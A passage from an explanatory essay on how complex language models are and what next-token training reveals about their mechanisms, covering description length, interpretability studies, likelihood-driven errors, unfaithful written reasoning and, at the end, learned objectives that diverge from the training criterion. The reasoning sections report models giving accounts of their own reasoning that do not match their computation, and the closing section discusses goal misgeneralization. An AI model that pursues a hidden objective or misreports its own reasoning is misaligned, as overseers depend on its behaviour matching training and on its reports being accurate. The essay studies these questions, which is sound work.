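Repeating the data had the opposite effect. When the team trained a model on the same 100 million tokens several times, its training loss kept falling but its code kept growing. The guarantee was best after about one pass. The number of weights stayed constant, so counting them would not have revealed the change.

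### Text, chess and images

The length of a model's description depends heavily on its training data. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens each of repeated strings, random strings, images and text. The code for the model was very short for both repeated and random strings, much longer for images and longest for text. The prequential code was similar in length for random strings, images and text because it records all the unpredictable details.

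Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to estimate epiplexity, the length of the model part of the best two-part code under a compute limit. They compared 5 billion tokens of web text, chess games and images, with a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Text had the highest epiplexity, then chess, then images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was detail the models could not predict, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels.

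In all three cases epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total. Most of the bits in a collection of text record which sentences people happened to write, and only a few describe patterns that help predict other sentences.

They also used published scaling laws to estimate epiplexity at a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ FLOP. Language again had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Dividing images into tokens differently raised their epiplexity considerably, so the ranking depends partly on how people present the data to the network. These estimates use the area under the loss curve, which Finzi and colleagues found is typically several times larger than the requential figure.

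If compute is unlimited, their formula for epiplexity becomes simple:

S = (β/(1 − β)) × B × D^(1−β)

where D is the number of tokens in the dataset and B/D^β is the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values of 411 and 0.28, a trillion tokens of text would have an epiplexity of about 100 billion bits, or 12.6 gigabytes. Ten times as much text would give only about five times as much structure, since new text increasingly repeats patterns that earlier text already contained.

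The limit is only as accurate as the scaling law used to derive it. It estimates how much information networks trained in the usual way would absorb from their training text, not the length of the shortest program that could describe the text.

### A billion weights from file to script

The different descriptions of the billion-weight model require different things from the person who receives them:

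| Description | Size | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 GB | Enough compute to run the model |
| Weights at 4 bits | 500 MB | The same, with a minor loss in performance |
| Requential code at 1 bit per weight | 125 MB | Enough compute to repeat a training run |
| Training code | 9 kB for microgpt, 330 kB for nanochat | A training run and all the text |

The requential code is one sixteenth the size of the 16-bit file. Its length is an upper limit on the information in the weights, so the model could be even simpler.

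An upper limit can't show that the model is more complex than its script, though, and nobody can prove a large lower limit for a particular file of weights. The best reason to think the model is more complex is a version of the counting argument for random tokens. Suppose the model reliably recalls a million unrelated facts, each of which could have been any of 1,000 equally likely alternatives. Each fact takes about 10 bits to specify, so the weights must hold about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. That is nearly 140 times the length of microgpt's script, not counting grammar, arithmetic or anything else the model has learned.

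Real facts are less independent than this, and a model can guess some of them from others. But names, dates and places are too arbitrary for a few hundred lines of general training code to contain them. A billion-weight language model therefore holds far less information than its file has room for, but almost certainly far more than its training script contains.

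## What the objective reveals about the mechanism inside

Knowing how many bits a model's weights hold doesn't explain how the model works. A mechanism is also simple in another sense if a person can describe it briefly and use that description to predict what the model will do. A table of letter pairs easily passes this test, because a person can find the row for the last letter and read off the probabilities. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for such descriptions of trained networks by working out which computations the weights carry out.

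Many people believe they already have a brief statement of how language models work, which is that they just predict the next word.

### The case for "just predicts the next word"

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made the best-known version of the claim in a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model strings together pieces of language according to how such pieces combined in its training text, without reference to what they mean. A person learns the word "Copenhagen" partly from maps, trains and people who live there, while a model trained on text alone learns it only from other words.

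Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, put it more cautiously in 2022. Suppose someone gives a model the opening "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it answers "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, the person has really asked which words are likely to follow that opening in the vast body of text people have written, rather than who first walked on the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to the question about words.

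This version claims that if likely continuations account for everything a model writes, we don't need to credit it with knowing or believing anything to explain its output. The argument can hold even if the model performs well, and Shanahan accepted that a good enough predictor could do many tasks that take intelligence in people.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call one use of this argument the "redescription fallacy". A critic describes the model's task in terms that make it sound trivial, then concludes, without examining how the model does the task, that it lacks some ability. By the same logic, a piano is only a set of hammers that hit strings, so it couldn't produce harmony.

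They are right about the mechanism. The letter-pair table, microgpt and Solomonoff's predictor all predict the next symbol, but in very different ways, so saying that a system predicts the next symbol doesn't explain how it works. But this reply doesn't settle Bender's point about meaning, because even an elaborate mechanism could lack any contact with the things words refer to.

### The comparison with evolution

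Scott Alexander gave a related reply in February 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten post about confusing levels. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum thinks about carrying the one, not about having children. A monk can even use his evolved brain to choose celibacy. Alexander argues that training similarly shaped a model's weights to predict tokens, and that we can't infer from this what the calculation inside looks like.

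Evolution shows that a short selection criterion can produce a complicated mechanism, so we can't conclude that a language model is simple inside just because it was trained to predict. But evolution applied the same criterion to bacteria, which are comparatively simple, so the comparison gives no evidence that a particular language model is complicated inside.

The analogy with evolution also has a weak point, because a pretrained model outputs exactly what training scored, a probability for each possible next token, whereas a brain's output from moment to moment is not a number of offspring. "Next-token predictor" therefore describes what a language model produces much better than "reproduction machine" describes what a person thinks.

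Alexander acknowledges that the comparison is slightly off. He writes that evolution corresponds better to the AI companies, since both designed a learning method. He compares next-token prediction instead to predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections to improve the prediction. On this theory, a child learns to add partly because adding helps the child predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

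This removes the mismatch between outputs, but it makes the argument depend on a theory of how brains learn. Someone who rejects predictive coding can still use the evolutionary counterexample, but has less reason to accept Alexander's stronger claim that people and language models are predictors in the same sense. With either version, finding out what mechanism is inside the network still requires examining the network.

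### A network that adds by rotating

Researchers have had their clearest successes with small networks on tasks that have exact rules. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with roughly 200,000 weights on addition modulo 113, in which counting returns to 0 on reaching 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network soon got its training sums right, but for a long time it failed on sums it hadn't seen, as a memorised list of answers would. Then its error on new sums also fell to nearly zero. The objective and the number of weights stayed the same throughout.

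The team worked out the final mechanism from the weights. The network turns each number a into an angle, aθ, where θ = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the angles for the two inputs using a standard identity:

cos((a + b)θ) = cos aθ cos bθ − sin aθ sin bθ

The network gives each possible answer c a score of cos((a + b − c)θ). The score is 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. With k = 1, the two numbers next to the right answer score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore adds up scores for a handful of values of k. At k = 50, the same two neighbours score −0.94.

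This short description of the mechanism predicts the network's answer to every sum. The training loss was low both when the network relied on memorised answers and when it rotated angles, so the loss didn't reveal the change of method.

Ordinary text has no single rule of this kind, so the result doesn't imply that a language model has an equally brief description.

### Rules made from word counts

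If a language model were close to a table of word sequences, simple counting rules would reproduce its predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how closely such rules match a model's predictions. He trained a network with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 generated from templates.

Each of his rules uses up to seven recent tokens. It keeps some, drops others, and accepts any token in place of the rest. It then counts what followed the matching passages in the training text. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed that exact phrase, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". With seven tokens, there are 378 different rules.

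For each token in 100 new stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the network's. He then checked whether the rule and the network had the same top prediction. For comparison, he used a single fixed method, called back-off, that always counts what followed the longest recent stretch found in the training text:

| Tokens of context available | Agreement with back-off | Agreement with the best rule |
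|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 48.7% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| 7 | 56.7% | 78.0% |

A different measure of closeness raised the last figure to 79%. The figure was 68% on Wikipedia, which is less repetitive than children's stories.

These high rates of agreement support the view that much of what a small model predicts follows local word patterns. They are much weaker evidence that the network uses such rules, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the network's prediction. For this reason, he calls the result a description rather than an explanation. When the rule is not chosen this way, agreement falls from 78% to 56.7%.

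Choosing a rule for each token also takes a lot of information. Picking one of 378 rules takes about 8.6 bits with labels of equal length. The network's loss on new stories is about 1.1 nats, or 1.6 bits, per token, so naming the rules would take more than five times as many bits as encoding the stories with the network. The rules also need counts from 480 million tokens of training text, so their short form doesn't give a short description of the model.

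Different counting rules fit different stages of training. Trott describes a 2024 study by Tyler Chang and colleagues of models with about 124 million weights. Early in training, the models' predictions most resembled the frequencies of single tokens, then counts of pairs, then of sequences of three, four and finally five tokens. Nguyen found a similar progression, in which predictions moved away from the rules with the shortest contexts while still approaching those with longer ones.

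Nguyen thinks leading models go well beyond rules of this kind. Answering a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, for example, takes more than counts of the words in the request. He suggests a similar analysis might work with categories of words instead of individual tokens, but nobody has written down such a set of rules.

### Short algorithms beside long lists

A single network can contain both simple and complex mechanisms. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the local learning coefficient for one attention head at a time in a language model with only two layers of attention. The coefficient measures how precisely the weights need to be set.

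In the second layer, the heads with the lowest values followed short algorithms. An induction head, for instance, raises the probability of whatever followed an earlier appearance of the current token. If a story contains "Roxy climbed" and "Roxy" comes up again, the head makes "climbed" more likely. Another head matched opening brackets with closing ones. The heads with the highest values had memorised many common token sequences, and those that had memorised more tended to have higher values.

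The same loss formula trained all these heads together. Wang and colleagues warn that their numerical estimates may be inaccurate, but they expect the order of the heads to be right.

Attention heads that share a label such as "induction head" can still differ. The model's two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. When the team disabled that head, the model's predictions worsened most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

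Finding a head that contributes to a behaviour is also not enough to explain it. Trott and a colleague looked for heads that help a model distinguish the lamb in "marinated lamb" from the lamb in "friendly lamb". Disabling the heads they found weakened this ability but didn't remove it, particularly in larger models, where other heads did overlapping work.

### Inside a commercial model

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using millions of "features", units that often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features raised or lowered others on the way to the output. They then checked this diagram by changing features in the real model.

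One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active and, together with features for naming a capital, led to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the model's answer to "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step that the prompt didn't mention.

In another prompt, the model had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written the line's first word, and suppressing "rabbit" made the line end differently. A model that produces one token at a time can evidently prepare for a word several tokens ahead.

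For 36 + 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

These examples are good evidence against the idea that the model only matches surface word patterns, because the researchers changed the proposed mechanism and the output changed as expected. But they don't explain the whole model. The team said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the diagrams left out part of the calculation. The method also took the attention patterns as given, so it couldn't explain why an attention head drew on one word and not another.

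A later Anthropic study examined how Claude predicts line breaks in text with lines of limited length. The rule is simple to state: start a new line if the next word won't fit. To follow it, the model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains.

Astral Codex Ten explains why counting the characters in a line is awkward for a network. With a separate feature for each count, a line of 100 characters would need about 100 features. A single feature that grew with the count would require finer distinctions than the network can make. The network instead arranges the counts along a coil in six dimensions and compares the current count with the expected line length by rotating one coil against another. This can work roughly like a clock with one hand for the count and another for the line length. If the first hand must turn forward five places to line up with the second, five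 characters are left.

Placing line breaks is a simple function, but the model computes it with a mechanism that isn't simple. Someone who knew only that the line breaks were correct would probably guess that the model uses a counter and a subtraction. That guess is a fair summary of the result but a poor description of what the weights do.

### A network built for short explanations

Part of the difficulty is that each internal number in an ordinary network usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so the mechanism for one task is hard to separate from the others. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether they could avoid this by training small transformers with nearly all the weights fixed at zero, which leaves each unit with only a few connections.

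They then gave the networks narrow tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the loss below a target. The surviving circuit for quotation marks had about a dozen parts. One unit detected a quotation mark and another recorded whether it was single or double. An attention head later located the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the string.

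Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks with a similar pretraining loss. The mechanism for a narrow task can therefore be very small, and a person can follow the circuit for quotation marks from start to finish.

The result doesn't show that ordinary models contain equally small circuits, because the researchers changed the training to favour the property they wanted, as Shuvaev and colleagues did with their compressed networks. Sparse networks also need much more computation than equally capable ordinary ones. The next-token loss was the same for both kinds of network, so the large difference in how easily people could understand them came from the constraint on the weights.

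### Failures that the objective predicts

The objective is a poor guide to the steps inside a network, but it has been useful for predicting mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the training task, predicting the next word in internet text, and asked what habits it would produce.

They defend this approach with examples from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later. They do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, relatives that depend much less on stored seeds. A biologist can predict this difference from the problem each bird faces, without knowing how either bird's memory works. The human taste for fatty food similarly reflects an environment in which such food was scarce. These examples are compatible with Alexander's argument from evolution that a criterion doesn't describe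 the thoughts it produces, because they concern a criterion's effects on behaviour.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which means moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

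The two shifts are equally hard to carry out, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special use, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Keeping the task the same and changing only the answer also had large effects:

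| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy when the answer is likely text | Accuracy when it is unlikely text |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |

The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a shift of 13, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones.

Bayes' rule gives one way to understand these errors:

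P(answer | input) ∝ P(answer) × P(input | answer)

The first factor on the right is how common the answer is as text, and the second is how well it fits the input. An example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) fits this pattern. GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh", two made-up words, with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", but GPT-4o gave "ranker zlmqwe", replacing the first string with an English word. Suppose its decoding favoured "rakibo" over "ranker" by 1,000 to 1, but "ranker" was 10,000 times as common in text. The product of the two factors would then favour "ranker" by 10 to 1.

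If the decoding were exact, the second factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the first factor couldn't change the result. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore decode rare sentences as well as common ones. These failures follow from the objective only if the mechanism also decodes imprecisely. We can predict the direction of the errors from the objective, but not their number.

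Some of the effect may come from the data rather than the objective. A model has seen far more examples of the shift of 13 than of other shifts, so a system that learned from the same text in some other way might also be better at it. The effect of answer probability is more closely connected to next-token prediction, since training directly rewards the model for giving likely text a high probability.

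### Whether newer models still show the effect

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, extended the tests to five models, including versions of Claude, Llama and Gemini. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) then repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before it answers. This model was often much more accurate than the earlier ones, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

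o1 initially had little trouble with rare versions of tasks. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, though the second version took far more reasoning tokens. Scores that high could hide a difference in difficulty, so the team made some of the tasks harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", which meant comparing later letters, it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

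This direct repeat dates from October 2024, and models have improved enormously since. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems. Later work on related tasks has found similar patterns:

- *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports 40,000 samples in which a model had instructions not to use a particular word. It used the word anyway in about 5% of samples when the word was unlikely to begin with, and in about 44% when it was very likely.
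- Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, gave eight models probability problems. Average accuracy was 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, and disguising the familiar wording of problems reduced performance by over 20%.

Performance on the ciphers can also improve without a new training objective. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that generates more explicit instructions for a task. The gains were larger for the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter wraps round the end of the alphabet. But GPT-4o got worse with the method, partly because it often gave "s" and "t" the wrong positions in the alphabet.

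People are sensitive to wording too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday reasoning about causes, and both groups' accuracy changed with seemingly arbitrary details of the question. Across types of question, the average accuracy of one model, Gemma, had a correlation of 0.89 with that of the human participants. People didn't learn to reason by training on internet text, so uneven accuracy of this kind isn't enough to show that next-token prediction causes it in models. The cipher tests are better evidence because McCoy and colleagues derived a specific prediction from the objective and varied the probability of the answer while keeping the task the same.

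### Written reasoning as evidence

The steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers may not reveal the mechanism that produces the answer. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is one reason for caution, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several experiments that provide more. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

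Kambhampati hypothesizes that these models do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the steps a model writes out work like mumbling to jog one's memory. They add text to the context that makes a suitable answer more likely, whether or not they form a valid argument.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this view and says that the company's model reasons as a person would. He attributes the findings of an earlier critical study by Apple researchers to a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Neither side disputes that an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in May 2026.

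That result is hard to explain as retrieval in any narrow sense, since nobody had published the solution. But Kambhampati's hypothesis allows a model to combine pieces of many earlier arguments, so a new proof doesn't refute it. The experiments on written steps show that the text can be a bad record of the calculation, but not whether the calculation itself follows a sound procedure. Outside researchers can't easily settle the matter for the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning.

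### From the training criterion to a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) challenges a similar inference people sometimes make about goals, namely that a system trained to achieve something will then pursue it. The paper distinguishes the criterion that training uses to adjust the weights from any objective that the trained network uses to choose between outputs. Training tests behaviour only in the situations it covers, so two objectives that lead to the same behaviour in all of those situations get the same score.

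Lauro Langosco and colleagues later demonstrated a gap of this kind in a simple video game. They trained a network to control a character, with a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When they put the coin elsewhere, the character often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

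For a pretrained language model, the corresponding mistake would be to assume that it tries to achieve a low loss. A system with that goal would have a reason to write text that is easy to continue, such as endless repetition. Pretraining never rewards this strategy, because the training text is fixed in advance and the model's predictions can't change which tokens come next. In reinforcement learning, the model's own responses do affect its reward, so the argument doesn't apply there.

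The main objection to Hubinger's argument is that it assumes a network contains a search process and a represented objective that guides the search. A language model's behaviour might instead come from many habits that apply in different contexts, with no single objective to compare with the training criterion. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar argument in 2024, treating a "goal" as a summary of how a network behaves and not as a separate part that training could fill with the wrong content. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves noted that a system can reliably produce a result without searching for it, as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle.

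The objection is strong against confident claims that a language model has a hidden objective, because finding one would require the kind of examination that has so far explained only parts of a few models. It is weaker against the narrower point about training. The character in the video game ran past the coin, so inferring its behaviour from the training criterion gave the wrong answer, whether the network represented "go right" as an objective or had only learned a habit of moving right.
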